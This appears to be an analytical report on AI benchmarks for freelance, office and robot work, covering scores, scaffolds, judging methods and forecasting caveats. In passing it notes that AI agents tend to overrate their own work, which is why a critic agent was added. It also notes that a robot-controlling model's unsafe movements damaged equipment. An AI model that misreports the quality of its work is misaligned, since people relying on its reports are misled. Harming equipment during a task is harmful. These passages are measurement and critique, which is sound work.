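One of the ten public projects asks for five short animated clips to market a new set of earbuds. The clips must show the soft silicone tips, a stem that comes off for replacing the battery, the charging case, and the left and right marks. The client supplied five still images: the earbuds from the front, back and above, the battery mechanism, and the case. The freelancer had to deliver the videos and 3D models of the earbuds and the case. According to Brand and Burnham, this took 60 hours, which makes it one of the longest public projects. Much of that time presumably went into details, because the freelancer had to work out the shape from flat pictures and keep it the same in every clip.

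An AI agent gets the same brief and images, a list of file formats that the judges can open, and an instruction not to ask questions. It works alone and leaves its files in a folder. Three judges independently compare these files with the freelancer's work and give one of three grades, and the majority decides. The lowest grade means the AI's work is worse than the freelancer's, so a reasonable client would refuse it. The middle grade means it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work does and the client would accept it. The highest means it is better than the freelancer's. If the freelancer's version has small flaws, the AI's version may have similar ones.

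The judges assess the whole result rather than checking it against a list of requirements. The makers had tried detailed lists and found that design work could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards. If a judge finds a flaw that makes the work unusable, such as a video that will not open, the judge stops the review.

GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, attempted the earbuds project and failed, so the project scored zero, the same as if the model had returned an empty folder. In 2025 the judges found poor quality in 46% of AI submissions, missing parts in 36%, unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies between files in 15%. Some submissions had several of these problems. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes mostly involved sound, images or text, such as effects for a retro video game, a singer's voice separated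 from the accompaniment, and a pair of Halloween advertisements.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when nearly every project fails. Two judges who each approved a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. At an approval rate of 41%, random judges would agree only 52% of the time, so a new agreement rate measured at today's scores would be far more informative. The benchmark's makers expected agreement to fall as AI work improved, and suggested using more experienced judges and longer reviews than the 2025 average of 11 minutes.

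The benchmark's makers also re-examined every project that the judges had passed, which took little work when the best system had passed only six. To check for good work that the judges had wrongly failed, two of the makers judged 50 random projects again and found none. A sample of 50 shows only that the rate of such errors was probably below 5.8%, a limit more than twice the top score at the time.

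To measure progress among failures, the judges also compared pairs of AI results and chose the one closer to acceptable. Their choices were converted into Elo ratings, as used in chess, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000 and a 400-point gap meaning odds of ten to one. The best system in 2025 scored about 510 and the weakest 411, so judges would prefer the best system's work in roughly 64% of pairs. Forecasters could use such ratings to track progress despite a floor effect, but the July 2026 announcement and Anthropic's November table report only automation rates.

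### Scores from October 2025 to November 2026

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Scaffold | Who ran or published it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Manus's own agent product | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% (16.1% in first reports) | Claude Code with control of a full desktop, and an AI critic | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
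| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Not stated in the results table | Anthropic |

The 2025 tests probably understated what the models could do. The desktop scaffold limited each project to one hour by default, and the average AI attempt cost $2.34, for work that clients had paid $633 for. GPT-5's score doubled, from 0.8% (two projects) to 1.7% (four), when it worked through a command line instead of controlling a desktop with mouse and keyboard.

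Brand and Burnham thought none of the early scaffolds suited the projects. The test computers ran Linux, which doesn't support professional programs such as Photoshop and Fusion 360, so models had to use less capable substitutes. The command-line version steered models towards one video generator, Veo 3, and its trouble with written text counted against them. The makers told Brand and Burnham that they had since installed more software and extended the time limit considerably. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 3.75% with these improvements, so poor tools were only part of the reason for the low scores.

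The July tests used a much more extensive setup. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes giving agents a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, a powerful graphics processor for tasks that needed one, and up to 24 hours per project. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the coding agents that developers use every day, with an added tool for clicking and typing. A second AI agent reviewed each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The critic was meant to counter AI agents' tendency to be too optimistic about their own work.

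Fable 5 came first with 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464* and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project in 240.

The rise from 4.2% to 15.8% doesn't show how much the models alone improved, because the scaffold improved too. Rerunning Opus 4.6 in the new scaffold would have helped to separate the two effects, but the July results cover only the three newer models. Those three can be compared more fairly with each other, though Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the other two had $50. This difference matters less than it seems, because the makers set the limits so that few projects would reach them, and Fable 5 cost more for the same amount of text. But $150 is close to the $200 that the median project cost a client,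 so on many projects an attempt that used the whole budget would save little money even if it succeeded.

In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gave scores for four models: 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. The results table doesn't identify the judges or scaffold and refers readers to the model's system card for methods. Scale AI's research arm, Scale Labs, ran the human judging for the earlier results. If Anthropic used a better scaffold or more lenient judges than the July tests did, that accounts for part of the rise since July. The comparison between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 is probably safer because both scores come from the same table and the gap is very large. Fable 5.1's score is also close to Fable 5's July score, which suggests that the July and November set-ups were not drastically different. Anthropic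 ran Fable 5.2 at "high" effort on the index but used a higher setting for at least one other benchmark, so the model might score more than 41.3% at a higher setting.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls the gain large and important, and thinks it establishes that the model can handle previously impossible tasks. The scores support this view. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, gives no confidence intervals, but the Wilson formula provides rough ones. October 2025's score of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects, has an interval of 1.2% to 5.3%. February's ten projects give an overlapping interval of 2.3% to 7.5%, so the first two records do not establish progress. July's interval runs from 12% to 21%, and November's from 35% to 48%. The gaps between Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are also too small to rank them. These intervals treat the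 projects as a random sample of similar work, and do not account for differences between judges or changes of scaffold.

The July projects also help explain the scores. One was to remake an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those from earlier models, but the Center for AI Safety still considered it unprofessional because the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 returned a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. None of the three Fable 5 results that the makers displayed would have passed.

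In July, the index's makers tried to convert these scores into time horizons, using the human times recorded for most projects, and found that it did not work. The method assumes that models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, but on the index their success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with project length. Models could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or play-test a game in real time, which a skilled person does quickly. A forecaster therefore can't assume that AI will complete the short projects first.

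A system's share of projects completed can differ from its share of the money available. In 2025, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, because its successes were mostly cheap jobs. Anthropic's table gives no dollar figure for Fable 5.2. That figure would be useful for forecasting wages or revenue, since the 41% of projects it completed could represent much more or much less than 41% of the money.

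### GDPval and the version with an AI judge

GDPval, from OpenAI, covers a much wider range of occupations with shorter tasks. It includes 44 occupations that people largely do on a computer, chosen from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total, of which 220 are public. In one task, an account manager has to prepare a quote for medical equipment from a price list and look up the relevant World Health Organization standards. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to combine two field reports on an insurance claim into one. Each task took experts seven hours on average.

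At least two human experts compared each AI result with a professional's and said which they preferred, or called it a tie. GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score in February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting had 50% wins and 21% ties. The gap between them is ten points if only wins count and three points if ties count too, so a forecaster has to check whether a source counts ties.

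A score of 74% on GDPval also means something different from 74% on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's judges decide which of two documents is better, while the index's judges also decide whether a client would accept the work. If an AI and a professional were equally good and 14% of comparisons ended in ties, the AI's GDPval score would be 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro was therefore already ahead of the professionals on this benchmark in early 2026, and much of the remaining range could only measure how far ahead AI was. Brand and Burnham add that some tasks may leave little room to improve on the professional's version, so nobody knows how high the win rate can go.

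Human judging is slow, so Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version, GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives every model a command line and a web browser in the same open-source scaffold. In the version that Brand and Burnham describe, another model, Gemini 3 Pro, compares pairs of results on the public tasks. The resulting Elo ratings rank models against each other, but they can't show how close any model is to a professional because the comparison includes no human work. Claude Opus 4.6 led in February 2026. In November, according to Mowshowitz, Opus 5.5 was ahead of Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, although Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high on the Remote Labor Index.

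AI judges can also be wrong about how good the work is. The Remote Labor Index tested an AI judge that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The judge was adjusted until it matched the human verdicts on four earlier systems, which had passed 3.3% of projects. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models almost correctly (the rank correlation was 0.90). The Center for AI Safety explains that a judge has to operate design software well enough to find hidden faults, and AI judges are weak at this, like the systems they grade. An AI judge that saw only GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, for example, would have missed the broken 3D model behind it. Ratings from AI judges are therefore useful for ranking models, but they don't give forecasters a reliable estimate of the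 share of jobs done.

### APEX-Agents

Professionals wrote the 480 banking, consulting and law tasks in APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor. The tasks take a person about two hours each, though experts timed only some of them. A typical task is to calculate what a company's payments to shareholders would be worth today if the company became a real-estate investment trust. The relevant documents are in a file system that also contains duplicates, half-finished work and material about unrelated companies. About 90% of tasks require only a written answer, which is easier for the AI judge to check than a 3D model.

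The top score on APEX-Agents was 30% in February 2026, by Claude Opus 4.6. By the end of July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 43.5%, counting only its first attempt at each task, according to Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*. These scores are success rates on a fixed set of tasks, so they are easier to track over time than GDPval-AA's relative ratings. But the benchmark's makers used language models to revise the tasks to make them harder, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how far this moved the tasks away from ordinary office work. If the revisions selected for things that models happened to find difficult at the time, scores could rise quickly once developers fix those weaknesses. All the tasks are public, so developers might also train on them.

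### Newer benchmarks and uneven progress

Anthropic's November table also includes two newer tests of office work, AA-Briefcase from Artificial Analysis and AutomationBench, which covers business workflows. The table's scores for four models show how much the apparent rate of progress depends on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% |
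| AutomationBench | 31.4% | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% |
| AA-Briefcase, rubric score | 61.5% | 66.1% | 61.2% | 52.0% |
| AA-Briefcase, Elo rating | 1669 | 1785 | 1800 | 1569 |

Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1 on the Remote Labor Index, 20 points higher on AutomationBench and less than five points higher on AA-Briefcase's rubric. Someone who followed only AA-Briefcase might have called the new model a minor update. Fable 5.2 has the highest rubric score on AA-Briefcase, but Opus 5.5 has a slightly higher Elo rating. Opus 5.5's 15-point lead means winning only about 52% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads AutomationBench with 53.9%, but the table has no Remote Labor Index score for it.

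The type of work may explain part of this. The index consists largely of visual work, and Fable 5.2's large gains in reading charts and controlling simulated robots, shown in the same table, suggest that its visual skills improved a lot. If this guess is right, the jump from 17.9% to 41.3% is stronger evidence of progress in design and animation than in accounting.

AA-Briefcase tasks also take agents longer than a simple question would. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that in July Opus 5 took 76 to 103 steps per task at its three highest effort settings, compared with 55 for Opus 4.8. At the highest setting, it took about 50% longer than Opus 4.8, which took 24 minutes. These are machine times, so they are weak evidence of how long a person would need.

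### Criticisms and repairs

Brand and Burnham's most general criticism is that the tasks in all three benchmarks consist of one written brief and one set of results, with no questions to the client and no revisions. Mazeika and colleagues accept the point and warn that a system with a perfect score on their index might still do worse than people on the kinds of work it leaves out. The AI critic added in July doesn't solve the problem, because it checks the work against the same brief and so can't catch requirements the client forgot to mention.

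Brand and Burnham also object that the tasks are too self-contained. They consider this less of a problem for the Remote Labor Index than for GDPval, because freelancers usually start with little more than a brief. APEX-Agents tries to address this with cluttered file systems, but it is hard to know whether artificial clutter resembles real clutter. All three benchmarks also remove private information, which may simplify the material.

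Web access causes a different kind of error. Over half of GDPval's tasks depend on research, and the pages they require can disappear. Brand and Burnham found only two public tasks with this problem so far but expect more. About 5% of the tasks are set at a time that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened. Scores on these tasks could therefore rise without any improvement in the models. The Remote Labor Index also allows web access but blocks the sites where some of the finished work appears, although copies may exist elsewhere. APEX-Agents runs without the web, which keeps it stable but removes a tool that analysts normally have.

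Under-elicitation affects more than the Remote Labor Index. APEX-Agents gives models 79 tools, many of them wrappers around common programming libraries that the models can already use directly. Brand and Burnham suspect that a plain coding agent would do better. For GDPval, OpenAI's own models had web search and a code interpreter, while testers ran Claude models through the public website. Testing through the website matches what ordinary users get but may not show what the models can do. When benchmark makers fix such problems, scores rise even if the models haven't improved, so a forecaster who connects the old scores to the new ones will overestimate the rate of progress.

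Safety filters can lower scores too. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's safeguards routed about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's November scores for its own models also have the safeguards on. The filters target cybersecurity and biology, so they probably rarely affect a request for earbud animations. Forecasters should prefer scores with the filters on if they are interested in what customers can buy, and scores with the filters off if they are interested in underlying ability.

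Finally, Brand and Burnham ask whether judges think like paying customers or react to how polished the work looks. The appendix to the Remote Labor Index paper partly addresses this. Judges watched training videos about common AI faults, such as nonsensical text in images and objects that change between files, and the makers revised the instructions and checked the judges' work until agreement was high enough. This should catch obvious faults, but a client who later tries to manufacture a product from a 3D model might find others that a 20-minute review would miss.

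### From a score to a whole job

Suppose a design studio has ten projects of 29 hours each, and an AI completes four of them acceptably. The staff still need 174 hours for the other six, and they have to review all ten to find out which four are good. If each review takes an hour, the studio saves 106 of 290 hours, or 37%. This assumes that the successes are spread evenly over short and long projects, which is roughly what the July results showed, and that the failed attempts save no time. A nearly finished 3D model may save some, so the figure could be higher. But if the staff spend half their week finding clients, agreeing on briefs and discussing revisions, which the index doesn't cover, the saving is 18% of their total hours.

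What a forecaster can infer about a whole job also depends on which benchmark the score comes from.

| Benchmark | What a higher score tells a forecaster | What it leaves open about a whole job |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | AI completes more freelance projects, mostly visual or audio, to a standard that a client would accept | Client contact, teamwork, work that judges can't assess on the spot, and the market value of the completed projects |
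| GDPval | Experts prefer AI documents, or rate them equal, more often across 44 occupations | Whether the work is usable without changes, and whether AI can find the right information inside a company |
| GDPval-AA | One model does better office work than another, in the opinion of an AI judge | How any model compares with a professional |
| APEX-Agents | AI finds and analyses information in cluttered files more reliably, in banking, consulting and law | Work that takes days, changing instructions, and judgement that a list of facts can't capture |
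| AA-Briefcase | AI meets more of a rubric's requirements or produces work that a judge prefers | How much of an employee's week such tasks make up, and what happens between them |

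## Robot benchmarks and how current systems score

GPT-6 Astra, a general language model that OpenAI released in September 2026, beat all 40 dedicated robot policies on RoboDojo, a benchmark of tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. However, it succeeded in only 22% of its attempts, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*. In October, a team led by the Chinese company SenseTime got the same model to 82% on RoboDojo by giving it demonstrations and up to ten times as many steps. The model failed all 11 times the team had it try to insert a plug with real robots, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026). Forecasts based on only one of these results could therefore differ widely.

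### Two ways for a large model to control a robot

Language models were first used in robotics as planners. In 2022, Google's SayCan broke an instruction to clean up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag, and other software produced the movements for each step. Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that producing the movements turned out to be the bigger obstacle. In 2023, Google researchers took a language model that could interpret images and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model. Given an instruction and a camera image, it output numbers for the gripper's next position and rotation. Its largest version needed four AI chips outside the robot and gave only one to three commands a second.

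Researchers usually test such a model by training it on demonstrations of the task, then letting it run until it succeeds or reaches a limit. Epoch AI warns that most robot demonstrations show systems fine-tuned for specific tasks in specific settings. Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that a system will succeed with objects, places or tasks outside its training data unless a test shows that it can.

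The newer method uses a general language model with no extra robot training. In a pilot test described in *VICTR* (2026), GPT-6 Astra first wrote its own control program, which connected to a real two-armed robot, sent it 30 target positions a second and enforced safety stops. The researchers then froze the program. During each attempt, Astra repeatedly used images from the robot's head and both wrists to plan one to three seconds of movement, which the program then carried out.

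Zhang and colleagues gave the model less freedom. It had two tools, one for setting a target position for either hand and one for giving up. Ordinary geometry software calculated the joint movements, and the model then received new images and the hand's remaining distance from the target. It could make up to 100 decisions per attempt.

The interface can affect the score as much as the model does. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), from the data company Toloka, tested Astra on a two-armed robot that had to select the right object. On the harder version of the task, Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it steered the arms from what it saw, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose prepared movements from text descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on the easier version. The SenseTime team found a similar effect on RoboDojo, where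 Astra's success rate fell from 15.6% to 9.7% when it had to specify joint angles instead of hand positions. A language model's low score on a robot may therefore reflect under-elicitation, as with the early scaffolds for remote work.

Good results with this method are very recent. Anthropic had tested earlier general models on Embody, a suite covering several robot bodies and ways of controlling them. Its Mythos Preview model had the best composite score, 0.389, against 0.115 for Opus 4. Anthropic concluded that models of that generation could not control humanoid robots without a separately trained policy. In an Anthropic test that Zhang and colleagues cite, general models completed between 0 and 5.5% of full tasks on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks.

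### RoboArena and its volunteers

RoboArena ranks policies on real robots without fixing the tasks. Its first study used seven universities with the same equipment, a single arm on a mobile, height-adjustable table. When a volunteer asks for a comparison to run, a central server picks two policies at random and sends only their network addresses, so the volunteer doesn't know which policies they are. The volunteer arranges some objects, writes an instruction, and runs both policies one after the other from nearly the same starting position. The volunteer then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, says which one they preferred, and explains why.

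An ordinary chess rating would treat all these comparisons as equally informative, but a task that is very easy or very hard for both policies says little about which is better. *RoboArena* therefore estimates the difficulty of the tasks along with the ability of the policies:

P(A beats B) = Σ*ₜ* ν*ₜ* · σ(θ_A + ψ_A,*t* − τ*ₜ*) · [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,*t* − τ*ₜ*)]

The sum runs over a few hidden types of task. For each type *t*, ν*ₜ* is how common it is and τ*ₜ* is how difficult it is. θ is a policy's general ability, ψ is how much better or worse it does on that type, and σ turns the total into a probability. Each term is roughly the chance that A succeeds and B fails. If A succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and B on 80%, A alone succeeds in 18% of comparisons and B alone in 8%. In the other 74%, both succeed or both fail, so the result doesn't show which is better.

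RoboArena's first study collected 612 comparisons of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, the researchers also ran every policy on every task, which took 4,284 attempts. RoboArena's ranking was closer to the ranking from this exhaustive test than one from a conventional test at a single site was.

RoboArena is much less useful for following progress over time. Volunteers can move on to harder tasks as policies improve, which the paper counts as an advantage. But an average progress score of 60 this year may reflect more ability than the same score last year, by an unknown amount. A forecaster can still track how often new policies beat an old one that remains in the pool. Like GDPval-AA's ratings, this shows only a trend in relative ability.

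Relying on volunteers also makes it possible to game the leaderboard. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* classes the unfinished evaluations of some RoboArena teams as benchmark hacking. Hiding the policies' names doesn't prevent this, because a volunteer sees how each robot moves before deciding whether to finish. Suppose a policy would win 50 of 100 comparisons, but somebody who recognises it abandons half of those it is losing. The record then shows 50 wins and 25 losses, a win rate of 67%. RoboArena marks policies that have few trials, which makes such a record less convincing, but a new policy with honest evaluations gets the same mark.

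An alternative to relying on many volunteers is to run every test in-house, as NVIDIA's staff do for RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark. Outsiders then can't submit flattering results. This keeps the list of models short, however, and according to the essay, NVIDIA's own newest model is at the top. The ranking may still be correct, but it depends on one company that also competes.

### RoboDojo and the rise of the language models

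*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines 42 simulated tasks with 18 tasks on real robots of three types. A nonprofit foundation runs the leaderboard without commercial funding. Developers can test their systems on the real robots over the internet, and the organisers standardise the hardware, layout, lighting and resets to keep results comparable.

The simulated tasks fall into five groups. Generalization tasks change the lighting, background and objects, with up to 25 irrelevant items on the table. In one Memory task, a conveyor belt carries an object out of sight, and the robot later has to pick a matching one. Precision tasks require accurate placement, Long-Horizon tasks have many steps, and Open tasks give instructions in unrestricted language. For each group, RoboDojo reports a success rate, which counts only completed tasks, and a "Score", which gives partial credit for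 progress. Astra's overall Score was 29.0, and its success rate was 22.5%.

Zhang and colleagues ran Astra 50 times on each of the 42 tasks, or 2,100 times in all. Its success rates were very uneven.

| Task group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5, the best robot policy overall | Best robot policy for this group, among the top nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
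| Long-Horizon | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Open | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Average of the five groups | 22.5% | 19.3% | |

Astra's lead depends on the Open group. Without it, DM0.5 would average 23.7% and Astra 20.4%. Open is the only group for which RoboDojo supplies no task demonstrations, so dedicated policies had nothing specific to learn from, which could be considered unfair to them. The group may still be the most relevant one for many forecasts, because a robot in a new workplace often faces tasks that nobody has demonstrated.

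The individual tasks show the same split. Astra arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no robot policy exceeded 4.7%. Astra also pushed a T-shaped block into place 60% of the time, against 0.7%. But it failed all 50 attempts to insert tubes into a rack, while the best policy succeeded 59% of the time. It built a tower in 2% of attempts, against 79%, and in one episode knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next. In a task based on mah-jong, it could pick out the right tile but never completed the task, while one robot policy completed it 90% of the time.

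Astra had two advantages in the test. It received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the robot policies did not, and the simulator paused while it computed its next action. These advantages probably don't explain the result, because OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 had them too and succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts. DeepSeek-Flash, a Chinese model, reached 1.9%. The jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra is another floor effect.

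Astra was at the top only briefly, according to Williams, and the systems that did better often combined it with a robot policy. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* compares several ways of combining it with π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. π0.5 succeeded in 6.9% of RoboDojo attempts on its own and 5.8% when Astra set its goals but did not check its movements. When Astra reviewed the proposed movements four at a time and could change or reject them, the rate rose to 25.8%. Adding demonstrations for Astra to study raised it to 54.2%. A related entry by the paper's team scores 49.2% on the public leaderboard.

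The best combination used about 19 million tokens (the units of text and images that a model processes) per attempt, or about $19 for a tabletop task by the team's rule of thumb of one dollar per million. But a robot policy can also lower this cost. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot reports that 50 RoboDojo attempts took 1.13 billion tokens when Astra controlled the arms alone and 625 million when it controlled them with π0.5. Astra and π0.5 together succeeded in 48% of attempts on the subset of tasks that Galbot used.

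### Language models on real arms

The highest score for a general model on real robots is the 97% that Robocurve reported for GPT-6.2 Astra, the version OpenAI released in November 2026. That score covers only the easiest tier, which contains six of the 18 tasks. The model's average over all 18 would be 32% if it failed completely at the other 12 and 97% if it did equally well on them, so its overall performance can't be inferred from the easiest tier alone.

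Robocurve's 97% may also include partial credit, as RoboDojo's Score does, rather than count only completed tasks. For example, a robot that completes eight of ten attempts and gets 85% of the way in the other two has a success rate of 80%, but scores 97 with partial credit. Charting the Robocurve figure next to success rates would therefore require first confirming that it is a success rate. Robocurve has since retired the benchmark, so there will be no later scores to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues had already described Robocurve's first Astra tests as a small set of custom tasks with its own interface, which also makes comparisons with other benchmarks difficult.

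Ember-0, from the robot infrastructure company XDOF, shows progress more clearly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, each repeated 30 times, for 480 attempts per model. Six identical workstations can run these attempts in a day. People then label the steps completed, failed grasps and collisions. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%, a difference far too large to be chance with this many attempts.

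The tasks include tilting a tray until a ball rolls into a bowl, pulling a towel to bring a toy within reach, and finding a marker hidden behind another object. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt. No model had unfolded the shirt in 143 earlier attempts. AI models that control robots had typically struggled with soft objects like these. XDOF already expects models to saturate Ember-0 soon.

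In October, Artificial Analysis previewed AA-Robotics, a benchmark in which language models control real robot arms in the company's laboratory. It has eight tasks, which take about half an hour each, so repeating every task 30 times for one model would keep an arm busy for five days without a break. The slowness of current language models therefore limits both how useful they are and how precisely anyone can measure them.

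### A simulated humanoid in the laundry room

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces the company's second benchmark, AA-Robotics-Sim, which runs in simulation and uses a robot that is harder to control. The model controls a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks include playing a melody on a toy piano, giving checkmate in one move, carrying a box to a shelf and pouring water through a coffee dripper. The pouring task requires at least 150 ml to pass through the dripper, with at most 5% spilled.

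Each model gets five practice attempts per task in different scenes. It then starts again in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it wrote during practice. The new scenes have different rooms, lighting and layouts, and details such as the melody or the height of the shelf also change. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can apply what it learned from practice in new scenes, but not whether it can do a kind of task it has never practised.

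GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest with 71.0, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, with 53.7. These scores include partial credit. Astra fully succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Fable in 43 and Sol in 41. Astra's 39 failures averaged about 26 points.

Astra's successes were also concentrated, with 40 of its 61 coming from four tasks. It was perfect on the piano, the abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and every model succeeded at the fourth task, walking to a goal without disturbing a package. No model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine, and the models left only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. On the remaining tasks, Astra succeeded a little under half the time. Its overall score of 71 therefore doesn't mean that it can do most household chores.

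Laundry and dishes are also among the chores people most want a robot to do, so the score for those tasks may be worth following separately. While that score is zero, it gives no early warning of progress, so a forecaster could look at partial credit, such as whether the robot can lift a shirt off the chair.

### The same model in simulation and on hardware

The SenseTime-led team tested GPT-6 Astra on 12 simulated benchmarks and then on eight real robots, including single arms, a pair of dexterous hands and a humanoid. Some results were nearly perfect, and others were total failures.

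| Test | Setting | GPT-6 Astra's successes |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long++, long tabletop tasks | Simulation, standard number of steps | Over 97% |
| DexJoCo, tasks for dexterous hands | Simulation, up to ten times the steps | 87.3% |
| RoboDojo | Simulation, up to ten times the steps | 81.9% |
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | Real robots | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth | Real robot | 2 of 4 |
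| Navigation and search | Real robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | Three real robots | 0 of 11 |

The simulated results rely partly on demonstrations that came with most of the benchmarks. Astra used these to write a package of instructions, example movements, pictures and Python programs, which the team froze before the test. On four tasks from SIMPLE, a humanoid benchmark, these packages raised the success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. They helped less when the test tasks differed from the demonstrations, so the high scores are weaker evidence than they seem that Astra's skills transfer to new tasks.

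Other groups found that demonstrations helped Astra little. Zhang and colleagues gave it one example per task and saw no overall benefit in 340 matched attempts, and *VICTR* reports that demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped π0.5. The findings may differ because a package built from many demonstrations and containing working programs is a much stronger aid than a single example.

Second, Astra had extra steps, and the simulation paused while it computed. RoboDojo's standard limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, but Astra averaged 55 minutes of computation per attempt. With the extended limit, an attempt took more than three hours. The extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, because it often detected a problem and tried again. Even on LIBERO-Long++, which it had nearly mastered, each attempt took about an hour and a million tokens.

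On the real robots, the team supplied no demonstrations and usually allowed an hour. People wrote Astra a description of the robot and its limits, and sometimes told it where to grasp an object. In one small test with dexterous hands, Astra failed all three attempts without prepared grasping movements and succeeded in all three with them.

Retrying is also slower and riskier on a real robot. In two of three plug attempts on one arm, the arm registered a collision and shut down, which Astra couldn't undo. Finger motors stalled and heated to 62 °C during repeated grasps, and an overheated torso ended both attempts at collecting flowers. On the humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of the time thinking, and one attempt at moving an object took over an hour. Zhang and colleagues, who also tried the model on real robots, report that its unsafe movements damaged equipment.

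The difference between simulation and reality may not explain the whole contrast, because the conditions and tasks also differed. Moving rigid objects worked about as well on real robots as in simulation. Even in simulation, Zhang and colleagues recorded no successes in Astra's 50 attempts to insert the tubes under the standard limits and without demonstrations. The cleanest test would give Astra the same plug in both settings, with the same demonstrations and the same amount of time. There were also few real trials. A robot that succeeded a fifth of the time would have nearly a one-in-ten chance of failing 11 times in a row.

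Some failures came from poor vision rather than clumsy movement. One robot could not see the mouth of a vase while holding a flower above it, and dropped the flower beside it. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm until the camera on its wrist had a clear view, then put the flower in. Zhang and colleagues saw Astra do the same in simulation, but they had recommended it in their instructions. Training demonstrations rarely contain such movements, because a human operator can look at the vase directly.

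### Burnt eggs and other things a score leaves out

Benchmark rules can also miss failures that would be obvious to a person. In BEHAVIOR, a simulated household benchmark, one task is to cook bacon. Under the task's rules, an attempt succeeds as soon as every slice counts as cooked and the refrigerator is open. Burnt bacon still counts as cooked, and nothing requires the robot to turn off the stove.

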